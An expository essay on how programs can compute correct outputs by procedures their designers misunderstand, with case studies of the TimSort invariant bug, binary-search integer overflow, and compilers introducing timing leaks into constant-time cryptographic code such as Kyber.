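# Whether a working system works the way its designers think

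## What a system computes and how it computes it

A computing system turns inputs into outputs. The function it computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and its procedure is the sequence of steps that leads from input to output. Different procedures can compute the same function. For example, a shopkeeper who counts change into a customer's hand and a till that subtracts the price from the amount paid give back the same amount. A system's designers can be wrong about its procedure even when every output anyone checks is correct.

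Programmers have this problem even with code they wrote themselves. It is worse with neural networks, the learned systems behind most current AI, because nobody writes the procedures these networks follow.

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, and verification is showing by test or proof that the system meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats specification, algorithm, program and implementation as separate layers of a computational system, and a claim that is true of one layer can be false of the next.

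### Three ways to add the numbers from 1 to n

Suppose a customer orders a program that takes a whole number n and returns the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. Three programmers each write one. The first uses a loop that starts from zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The second uses a formula that multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the product. The third stores a table of the first 100 answers and looks up the nth. The customer tests each program on every n from 1 to 100, and all three pass.

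The table has no entry for n = 101. The loop and the formula keep giving the same answers well past that point, but they eventually differ because computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space. A signed 32-bit integer, a common choice, cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A calculation that passes this limit overflows, and on many systems the result wraps round to the negative end of the range. The formula computes n(n + 1) before halving it, so it needs room for twice the answer. At n = 46,341 the product is 2,147,534,622, about 51,000 over the limit. The loop never stores a number larger than the answer, so it stays correct up to n = 65,535, the last n whose sum fits.

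| n | Right answer | Loop | Formula | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 101 | 5,151 | 5,151 | 5,151 | none |
| 46,341 | 1,073,767,311 | 1,073,767,311 | −1,073,716,337 | none |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | 2,147,450,880 | −32,768 | none |
| 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | −2,147,450,880 | 32,768 | none |

The programmer who wrote the formula may well have believed that it works for every sum that fits in a signed 32-bit integer. It fails for 19,195 of these sums, and no test up to n = 100 would have revealed this. The customer might falsely believe that the table program adds numbers. Whether either program is faulty depends on the specification. If the customer ordered sums up to n = 100, all three programs are correct, but if the order was for every sum that fits in a signed 32-bit integer, only the loop is.

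Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated set. The loop and the formula are equivalent on whole numbers of unlimited size. After one round the loop's total is 1, which is what the formula gives for n = 1. If the total after k rounds is k(k + 1)/2, then adding k + 1 makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is what the formula gives for the next number, so the two agree for every n. In 32-bit arithmetic, the formula can be repaired by halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying. It then matches the loop on every n up to 65,535. Equivalence depends on which set of inputs is stated. On the numbers 1 to 100, the loop and the table are behaviourally equivalent too.

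A weaker relation is agreement on the tested inputs only. The table and the loop agree only in this sense if n = 101 matters, and so do the loop and the unrepaired formula if n can reach 46,341. In both cases, the test results are the same as they would be if the programs agreed on every input.

Procedures can also produce the same outputs but differ in something the specification omits. To sum the numbers up to 65,535, the loop makes 65,535 additions, while the repaired formula needs a handful of operations. Both meet a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs, but the difference matters to someone who has to run the program a million times, as do differences in memory or electricity use.

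### The distinction in logic and in cognitive science

In *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, Selinger (2008) describes two ideas mathematicians have of what a function is. On the modern view, a function is a set of input-output pairs, and two functions are extensionally equal if they give the same output for each input. On an older view, a function is a rule for calculating, and two functions are intensionally equal if they are given by essentially the same formula. Selinger thinks the older view often suits computer science better, because programmers and users care how long an output takes and how much memory it uses. Mukund (2004) gives the example of sorting algorithms, which all define the same function, though nobody would treat the fast and slow ones as interchangeable.

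It is hard to say when two procedures are "essentially" the same. A loop that counts down from n to 1 makes the same additions as the original loop in reverse order, and it is not obvious whether that makes it a different procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives a simpler example, the rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1, which always produce the same output. Yet in the lambda calculus, the logician Alonzo Church's notation for functions, nobody can prove that the two expressions denote the same function without adding a further principle. The entry also warns about the term "intensionally equivalent", which philosophers of language apply to functions that give the same values in every possible world. The two rules are equivalent by that standard, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world.

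Cognitive scientists studying the brain arrived at a similar division. Marr (1976) argued in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the central nervous system needs description at four nearly independent levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. Marr's *Vision* (1982) uses three: computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. For the summing program, "return the sum from 1 to n" belongs to the computational level, the loop and the formula are algorithms, and the implementation might be a chip or a clerk with a pencil. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, points out that many algorithms can reach the same computational goal and many physical systems can run the same algorithm.

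The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a mind, as Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, accordingly gives the architecture its own level between algorithm and implementation. The summing formula shows why a separate level might be useful. On a chip with no multiply instruction, the formula's single multiplication becomes a series of additions, and the formula starts to resemble the loop. Richardson and colleagues find Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser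 match on seven features of the problem-solving process, such as trial and revision, so the term now has two meanings in the literature.

Their example of a merely weak match is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. But when experimenters remove the task instructions or replace them with misleading ones, its predictions often still fit what people chose. A system that worked from the meaning of the instructions ought to do worse without them. The result therefore counts against the most natural guess, that Centaur works this way, but it doesn't show what Centaur does instead.

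Running time, like outputs, is indirect evidence of the procedure a program uses. If a summing program takes ten times as long when n is ten times as large, it probably uses a loop, but it could also be using the formula with a delay built in. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises the same problem for the human mind. It argues that neither processing times nor people's reports of their own thinking can decide between rival computational models unless the states in the models correspond, type by type, to states of the brain. For a summing program, anyone can settle the question by reading the code.

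### Why testing cannot close the gap

Tests check a function at only some of its inputs. The customer's 100 tests fit the formula n(n + 1)/2, but they fit equally well if the product (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 100) is added to it. That product is zero for every n from 1 to 100, but at n = 101 it is 100 × 99 × … × 1, a number with 158 digits. Infinitely many variations of this kind pass the same tests. Dawson calls the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available information does not support a unique conclusion. His example is Gold's 1967 proof that a finite number of sample sentences cannot single out the grammar behind them unless the grammar is of the simplest type.

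Testers can check every input only when there are few enough of them. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer running a billion tests a second would finish them in under five seconds. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years at the same speed. Even after testing them all, the tester would know only what function the program computes, not how the program computes it. The loop and the repaired formula would give identical results for every n up to 65,535, so a tester could not tell from the results which one produced them.

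A proof can cover inputs that no one will ever run, as the argument about the loop and the formula did. But Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. His theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "returns the sum from 1 to n for every n". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

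No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it computes the sum from 1 to n. Suppose a checker could. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns the sum from 1 to n. The new program computes sums if A halts on i, and otherwise never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether A halts on i, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

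The theorem rules out only a general method that works on all programs. People can still prove a particular program correct, require programmers to supply a proof with their code, or build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains a multiplication, which a reader can check by looking. Finally, it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed number of states can in principle be checked exhaustively, but this brings back the problem of the 585 years.

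### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme version of the lookup table to criticize the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He first strengthened his opponents' position by defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, so that the result wouldn't depend on how gullible the judge is or how clever the questions are.

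Block then described a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only so many letters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In his example, a large and clever team lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps basing the replies on a definite character such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but according to Block the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised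 much the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

Block considers the objection that he has merely given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so that they are really playing each other. Most people who learn this stop admiring Jones's chess, and they do not feel that they have changed what they mean by "good at chess". Block grants that Martians whose minds worked quite unlike human ones could still be intelligent. He claims only that some procedures rule out intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even that, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. The two sides disagree about what "intelligent" means, but both accept that the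 machine replies by looking things up, which is enough to distinguish the function it computes from the procedure it uses.

Nobody could build a system that converses from a complete list of possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 strings of ten words, and an hour's conversation is much longer than ten words. So a real system of ordinary size that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up cannot be using such a list. Its good behaviour rules out that one procedure but leaves many others possible. Correct answers from the summing program don't rule out a table, because a table of all 65,535 answers takes only about a quarter of a megabyte, and a program that used one would fit on any phone.

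### Procedures that nobody wrote

A neural network is a calculation built from many small, similar steps. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The value a unit has for a given input is its activation. A simple example is a network with two input units, which hold n and n², and one output unit that multiplies each by a weight of ½ and adds the results. With these weights, the network computes the summing formula, which for n = 100 gives 50 + 5,000 = 5,050.

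Those weights can be set by training instead of by hand. The designers start the network with arbitrary weights, run it on examples and measure its error by a rule they have chosen, called the objective. A training program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The final weights are easy to read when there are only two, but a large network can have billions.

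Training can also produce a network that is correct only within the range of its examples. For example, a network might receive only n and be made of many units that replace negative totals with zero. The graph of its output is a chain of straight segments, and with enough segments the rounded output can match all of the first 100 sums. Past the last bend, though, the graph is a straight line, while the true sum grows roughly with the square of n, so the network must eventually give wrong answers. Tests up to 100 would not reveal this difference from the loop.

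Most language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each position in the text has its own list of activations, which each layer updates in turn. Components called attention heads move information from one position to another. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry something about "France" to the last position, where the network predicts the next word. Other parts of each layer work on each position separately. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the system picks the token with the highest score unless the user has asked for some randomness.

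Researchers can inspect all these numbers, and they can also intervene by changing an internal activation to see how the output changes. In the two-weight network, suppose they keep n at 100 but give the second unit the activation it would have for n = 10, which is 100 instead of 10,000. The output falls from 5,050 to 100, which shows that the network uses the square of n and how much the square contributes. A table of answers has no such part to change. Swapping activations between runs in this way is called activation patching, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the tools for studying how networks realise their processes.

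The phrase "programmed to do" therefore fits a trained network less well than a hand-written program. A programmer who writes a loop chooses each step and can point to the line that performs it. The designers of a trained network choose the data, the objective and the general layout of the units, and the training program sets the weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* counts the objective as an advantage for anyone who studies these systems, because people wrote it and can reason from it to behaviour they understand less well. The advantage is limited because an objective only scores outputs on the training examples. It does not specify the steps between input and output, or how the network should handle inputs that never came up in training. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, have learned two different procedures for it. Similarly, for any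 recurrent network, whose signals loop back for a fixed number of rounds, there is a feed-forward network that computes the same function without loops.

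## A sorting routine whose authors were wrong about how it worked

Tim Peters designed the sorting routine TimSort for the programming language Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that use it well into the billions. It sorted lists correctly for years while its programmers believed something false about how it worked. A group of researchers discovered the mistake in 2015, when they tried to prove the Java version correct and could not. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of their work.

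### The merging rule and what depended on it

TimSort makes use of any order a list already has. It reads the list from left to right and divides it into runs, which are stretches already in ascending or descending order. It reverses descending runs and extends runs that are too short by sorting the next few elements into them. In Java, every run except possibly the last has at least 16 elements.

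The routine keeps the lengths of the runs on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, called the top. From time to time it merges two neighbouring runs into one sorted run and replaces their lengths with the sum. When it reaches the end of the input, it merges the remaining runs.

Peters wanted to merge runs of similar length, which saves work, and to keep few runs waiting. So each time the routine adds a run, it merges runs until each length is greater than the next one and greater than the sum of the next two. These two conditions form an invariant, which is a condition that programmers claim holds every time a program reaches a given point. This invariant was supposed to hold for the whole stack before the routine added each new run.

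Java's programmers relied on the invariant to decide how much space to reserve for the stack. If five runs are waiting, the newest has at least one element, and under the invariant the four before it have at least 16, 17, 34 and 52, for a total of at least 120. A list shorter than 120 elements could therefore never have more than four runs waiting, and Java reserved five slots for such a list. The minimum lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, so even the longest list Java allows, with about 2.1 billion elements, would need only 39 slots, and Java reserved 40. If the stack needed more slots than Java had reserved, the program would stop with an error.

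### A stack that breaks the rule

Suppose the stack contains runs of length 120, 80, 25 and 20, with the newest last. The invariant holds, because 120 is greater than 80 + 25, 80 is greater than 25 + 20, and 25 is greater than 20. The algorithm then adds a run of length 30.

The routine checks the top three lengths, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, it merges the middle run with the shorter of its two neighbors, the 25, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then checks the top three again. This time 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30, so it stops, at a line where the Java source has the comment "Invariant is established", even though 120 is less than 80 + 45.

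The routine never checked the 120, which had to exceed only 105 before the merge but has to exceed 125 after it. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) points out that Peters's original description stated the rule only for the three topmost runs. The rule does hold for those three when merging stops. The mistake was to think that checking the top three every time would keep the rule true for the runs below them.

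The output is still correct. A list with these five runs has 275 elements, for which Java reserves ten slots, and the stack never uses more than five. The final merges then put everything in order, so a tester who looked only at the sorted list would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why years of use did not reveal it

The program fails only if a single list breaks the rule many times, so that the run lengths grow too slowly and the stack fills up. De Gouw and colleagues worked out how to construct such lists, whose elements can be zeros and ones. For example, the list 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 has runs of length 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how many stack slots their lists need and how many Java reserved at different times.

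| Elements in the list | Slots needed | Reserved at first | After the first repair | After the 2015 repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 49 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 | 40 | 49 |

The first repair followed an earlier bug report to OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java's open-source code. In that report, *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, an anonymous reporter had already identified the broken invariant and proposed checking one more length. The maintainers instead increased the number of slots from 19 to 24 and marked the bug as fixed. The routine was therefore supposedly in good order when De Gouw and colleagues chose it. It could still fail, but it took a list of about 67 million elements.

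Few programs sort lists that long, and almost none of those lists would have the right run lengths in the right order. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to include such lists. A comment in Debian's Java test file *TimSortStackSize2.java* lists a test with a billion elements and 8 gigabytes of memory among those "not for regular execution on all platforms".

### How the attempted proof exposed the mistake

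The researchers used KeY, a tool for proving Java programs correct. The user specifies what must be true before and after each part of a program runs. KeY then works through the code using symbols instead of specific numbers, so one proof covers every input.

Verifying the merging code required a proof that the whole stack obeyed the rule when merging stopped. The code guaranteed this for the third length from the top and for every length older than the fourth, but not for the fourth itself, which is the 120 in the example. The failed proof therefore showed which check was missing and roughly where to add it. De Gouw and colleagues report that writing a precise specification was enough to reveal the broken invariant in an afternoon. Specifying and proving most of the repaired program took about three months of one person's work.

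Their preferred repair makes the routine check four lengths instead of three. On the stack 120, 80, 45, 30, the 120 is too small to pass the repaired check, so the routine keeps merging. It joins 45 and 30 into 75, then 80 and 75 into 155, then 120 and 155 into a single run of 275.

The team completed the proof of the repaired version in 2017. It took nearly three million steps, about 99% of which KeY found automatically. The proof shows that the program always finishes without an unexpected error, but not that it sorts. The team had intended to prove that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, but gave this up once they found the bug. The specification for the routine as a whole requires only that it finish normally on any legal input, so a program that returned every list unchanged would also satisfy it. Programmers still rely on tests and on reading the code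 for confidence that TimSort sorts. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) confirms with a different tool that the repaired merging rule keeps the invariant.

### The repairs in Python and Java

Python had the same fault, though it reserved 85 slots. Peters (2015) gave the bug low priority because no existing machine had enough memory to hold a list that would trigger it, but added that "It should be fixed anyway". The next day, *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to* (Peterson, 2015) replaced one line with two so that the routine checked the fourth length. Android's developers also restored the invariant, with a slightly different check that de Gouw and colleagues proved correct as well.

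Java's maintainers enlarged the stack again, from 40 slots to 49. The 2015 analysis had offered this as an alternative, though its authors did not favour it. In the maintainers' email discussion, Roger Riggs asked whether the developer, Lev Priima, had considered restoring the invariant. Priima (2015) replied in *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824*, "Just briefly looked at it, w/o evaluating formal proof". The next day Priima supported the figure of 49 by noting that the paper also gave it and that a test with 2,147,483,644 elements had passed.

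But 49 was also wrong. It rested on a lemma that the 2015 team had proved by hand and not checked with KeY, though the machine-checked part of their work held up. The lemma stated that two neighbouring lengths on the stack can never both break the rule. Auger and colleagues found a counterexample with the run lengths 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2, 27. Java's version reduces these to 109, 83, 56, 28, 27 and stops merging. Two neighbours now break the rule, because 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28. Auger and colleagues used this to construct a list that needs 50 slots.

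The 2018 team reported the new fault to OpenJDK as *JDK 8203864*, and the maintainers fixed it in Java 11.0.1 and 12. Java has kept TimSort but now checks the fourth length. In Python's 2018 discussion *Replace list sorting merge_collapse()?*, one contributor argued that other merging rules would be easier to reason about and would make the maximum stack size easy to compute "instead of the current puzzle". Since version 3.11, released in 2022, Python has used a different rule, called powersort, to choose which runs to merge.

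### Binary search and the size of an integer

Binary search, a much shorter routine, looks for a value in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) included a version that he had proved correct and tested. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a bug in that version and the same bug in the one Bloch had written for Java. Java's version had been in use for about nine years when it broke someone's program.

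The fault is in the line that finds the middle, which computes (low + high) / 2, where low and high are the first and last positions still being searched. When a program searches a list of 1.5 billion elements, numbered from 0, for a value in the upper half, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999 after one comparison. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer and wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about minus one billion, and no list has an element at that position. Java stops with an error, and in C the consequences are unpredictable.

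One of Bloch's repairs computes low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the same middle without forming the large sum. He also offered a repair for C, but two years later a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed out that it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and Bloch corrected it.

Bentley's argument is sound for whole numbers of unlimited size. His description of the line, that it sets the middle to the average of the two ends, is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in machine arithmetic. TimSort's invariant is false in both, since 120 is less than 125 in either. Tracing TimSort by hand can therefore expose the mistake, given the right five numbers, whereas tracing binary search with ordinary arithmetic will always show it to be correct.

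Some programmers denied that binary search was at fault. Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blames languages that use machine arithmetic, and the line is indeed correct in a language whose integers grow as needed. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but Java's routine can still crash on lists with more than a billion elements, which its specification covers.

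Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. Testing would hardly have helped in 1986, when a list of a billion elements was, by his own account, inconceivable. The error would have shown up in a proof that accounted for the limited range of a computer's integers. KeY users can choose between ideal integers, which de Gouw and colleagues consider suitable only for teaching and academic purposes, and two settings that allow for Java's limits. With either of those two settings, the proof of binary search would have failed at the faulty line. While proving TimSort, the team found a possible overflow in the code that lengthens short runs, but it was harmless because the rest of TimSort never calls that code with numbers that would cause it.

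### Whether such rare faults matter

Nearly everyone who reported the TimSort fault agreed that it would almost never happen by accident. If Peters was right about memory, it posed no practical risk to Python in 2015. One could reasonably say that programmers should spend their time on faults that people encounter.

The chance of an accidental crash is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be, so it is less reassuring where somebody else chooses the input. The first person to report the bug in Java warned that an attacker could crash a service by sending it a suitable list. Before the first repair, a list of 65,536 elements was enough, and Android still had the old limit in 2015.

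A fault can also become less rare while the code stays the same. Lists of a billion elements were common at Google by 2006, so a fault that could not have affected anyone when Bentley published his routine had become a practical problem. The extra check that repaired TimSort did not noticeably slow it down. Fuchsia's *Fix timsort invariant loop re* (2015) made the change even though a stack of 128 slots made a failure "nearly impossible", because the fix was simple.

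A low failure rate is also poor evidence that anyone understands the program. After the 2015 repair, de Gouw and colleagues objected that nobody fully understood the algorithm Java was using, and said they did not know how to state a correct invariant for it. Auger and colleagues later proved that this version's running time grows no faster than n log n for a list of n elements, as its users had assumed. But the proof was much harder without the invariant, and for the stack, it guaranteed only that 86 slots would always be enough.

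A belief about a program can be false even when the program has no fault. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) used KeY to prove that Java's second sorting routine, dual-pivot quicksort, is correct, but they also found that an invariant written into its source code does not hold. Users could never notice this, but a programmer who relied on the invariant to change the code could introduce a fault, as Java's programmers did when they relied on a false invariant in TimSort to size its stack.

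## Cryptographic code whose method the compiler changed

Suppose a lock stores a secret 16-byte code and compares it with the code a visitor types. One routine compares the bytes in order and stops at the first mismatch. Another always reads all 16 bytes, records whether any differed, and answers at the end. The two routines give the same yes or no for every pair of codes, so they are behaviourally equivalent.

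Their running times differ, though. The routine that stops early takes longer when more bytes at the start of the guess are right, so anyone who can time it precisely learns how many bytes matched. There are 2^128 possible codes, far too many to try, but someone who can confirm the bytes one at a time needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, because each byte has only 256 possible values. The routine that reads every byte takes the same time wherever the mismatch is, so timing it doesn't reveal how many bytes matched.

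A programmer who knows this will write the routine that reads everything. But the processor runs a translation of the source code, and the translation may use a different method.

### Constant-time code

Cryptographic programmers try to prevent such leaks by writing "constant-time" code, in which secrets must not affect which instructions the program runs or which memory addresses it uses. Addresses matter because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the speed of one read can reveal what the program read earlier. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, call "constant-time" a misnomer because the rule restricts what the program does and does not mention time.

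The rule forbids an "if" that tests a secret. Suppose a program needs the number 1,665 when a secret bit is 1, and 0 when the bit is 0. The obvious code tests the bit and takes one of two branches. Constant-time code instead turns the bit into a mask of sixteen ones or sixteen zeros, then applies the AND operation to the mask and 1,665. AND keeps each binary digit of 1,665 where the mask has a one and clears it where the mask has a zero.

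| Secret bit | Mask | Mask AND 1,665 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000000000000000 | 0000000000000000, which is 0 |
| 1 | 1111111111111111 | 0000011010000001, which is 1,665 |

The program carries out the same steps in both cases, and only the data differ.

### What a correct compiler may change

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. Most compilers also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space. A compiler is usually considered correct if the compiled program behaves as the language standard says the source program should. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, point out that language standards often don't specify running time, power use or what stays in memory after a calculation, so an optimisation can change all of these and still be correct.

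They make the definition precise by specifying what an observer can see. One of their example programs sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3, so both finish with y equal to 6. An observer who sees only the final y cannot distinguish the programs, but one who also sees x can. Whether two programs are equivalent therefore depends on the observer, which proofs about compilers usually leave unstated.

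A careful programmer overwrites a secret key with zeros once the program has finished with it. Nothing reads the zeros afterwards, so the overwriting has no effect on the program's output. The GCC compiler deletes such steps by default when optimisation is on. Researchers have proved this optimisation correct, yet it leaves the key in memory. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that an algorithm can efficiently check whether such a deletion preserved a program's outputs, but that no algorithm can decide in every case whether it created a new leak.

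The compiler can change timing in the same way. In another example from D'Silva and colleagues, a programmer tries to make the two branches of an "if" take the same time by giving each branch one multiplication and one addition. One branch multiplies a variable by 15 and adds 3, while the other computes 2 × 15 + 3. The compiler can work out the constant in advance, so it replaces the second calculation with 33. The results are still right, but the branches no longer take the same time.

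Even the comparison routine from the start of this section is at risk. *How Optimisations undermine Cryptographic Software* (Meusel, 2026) shows a password check whose loop was meant to keep comparing after a mismatch. GCC 15.2 compiled it into a loop that stops at the first mismatch. GCC could do this because once the variable that records a match is false, nothing later in the loop can make it true. The source code did go through every round of the loop, but it was not strictly constant-time because it used C++'s "&&" operator, which skips its second half when the first half is false.

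### The branch in Kyber

Masks are supposed to be safer because they leave no branch for the compiler to unbalance. Purnal's *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (June 2024) describes a case where the compiler put a branch back. Kyber is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, and the US standards institute NIST has since standardised it as ML-KEM. Kyber's designers published reference code, which several software libraries incorporated.

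One function in that code uses the mask described above to turn a secret 256-bit message into 256 numbers, 1,665 for each bit that is 1 and 0 for each bit that is 0. According to PQShield, the company where Purnal found the problem, the compiler Clang determined that the mask could only be all zeros or all ones, so the result could only be 0 or 1,665. Clang then generated the instructions that its rules of thumb rate as fastest on an x86 processor. These instructions test the secret bit and, if it is 0, jump past the step that loads 1,665. When PQShield compiled a naive version of the function, written with an "if", the inner loop looked the same.

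Each of the 256 numbers was still correct, so a test of the outputs would have passed. But the jump leaked enough for Purnal to recover a complete secret key on a laptop in about ten minutes, using only timings of the whole operation. The jump is a tiny part of that operation, which takes more than 100,000 processor cycles.

The same Kyber source code could leak on one computer and be constant-time on another, depending on how it was compiled. Clang versions 15 to 18, for example, produced the branch when set to optimise for size. At two common speed settings, they produced both the branch and code that processes several numbers at once, and the program appeared to use the latter.

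The Kyber team repaired the function by moving the choice between the two numbers into a separate file. Compilers usually work on one file at a time, so Clang could no longer determine that the secret value was always 0 or 1. In the discussion of Purnal's report, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether the repair would fail as soon as someone turned on optimisation across files. He preferred to mix the secret with a variable that is always zero but that C does not allow the compiler to treat as fixed. Both repairs make the code harder to analyse, so a better optimiser might undo either of them. Bernstein found it more convincing to write such code in assembly language, where the programmer chooses each instruction, and he recommended automated checks of the compiled program for everything else. Another participant, Watson Ladd, argued that "we're at the mercy of future smarter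 compilers" unless compilers have to follow explicit rules about timing.

### How common the problem is

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of GCC and of LLVM (the compiler toolkit on which Clang is built), and got 5,716 working binaries, or compiled programs. They then ran the cryptographic functions in an emulator and recorded every instruction and memory address. They fixed all randomness and changed only the secret key between runs, so any difference had to come from the key. After setting aside leaks already in the source code, they found secret-dependent branches or jumps in 7.5% of the binaries and secret-dependent memory addresses in 6.4%.

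These percentages do not measure how much of the software in everyday use is affected. The team compiled some combinations that the libraries' developers do not support, and the problem was more common on less popular processors. On the other hand, the team made only eight recordings of each function, so they could have missed leaks that appear only with particular keys. They also found some leaks in programs compiled without optimisation, so turning it off is not a complete remedy.

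Their most telling result concerns HACL\*, a library whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. When compiling for two kinds of processor, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced masks in that code with branches at every optimisation setting except "none". The proof was still correct, because it was about the source code. D'Silva and colleagues recall that Ken Thompson prominently raised the question of trust in compilers in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. His general point was that reading a program's source code is not enough to establish what the program does when it runs.

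Newer compilers may make the problem worse. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, compiled the same code with LLVM 12 and LLVM 18 and found leaks in two routines of the BearSSL library that appeared only with the newer version. LLVM simplifies the mask into an internal instruction that selects one of two values. This is harmless if LLVM then translates it into a conditional move, a processor instruction that makes the choice without a jump. But several later optimisations can turn the selection into a branch. In one BearSSL routine, switching off the optimisation responsible allowed another to introduce the branch, and switching that off still left a third that could do so.

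Disabling the harmful optimisations removed all the leaks that compilers had added to constant-time code in Geimer and Maurice's tests, and slowed the code by less than 4% on average. They warn that other optimisations could also introduce leaks, so their list of settings is a practical remedy but not a guarantee. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025), which tested six compilers with a different set of tools, likewise found that code that looks constant-time only sometimes compiles to a constant-time program.

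Programmers and compiler developers disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect users to know the language specification and its assumptions, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Under the C standard, the compiler developers have a good case, because Clang's version of the Kyber function does everything the standard requires. C gives programmers no standard way to require more.

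### CompCert's theorem and its limits

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Barthe and colleagues put the proof at 100,000 lines and six person-years of work. The theorem is that if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of the machine code is a possible behaviour of the source program. A source program can have more than one possible behaviour because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order of evaluating parts of an expression. The theorem does not apply to programs that do something the C standard leaves undefined.

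The strength of the theorem depends on what counts as observable. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, a talk on the same project, Blazy (2019) defines a program's observable behaviour as whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, together with its sequence of inputs and outputs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

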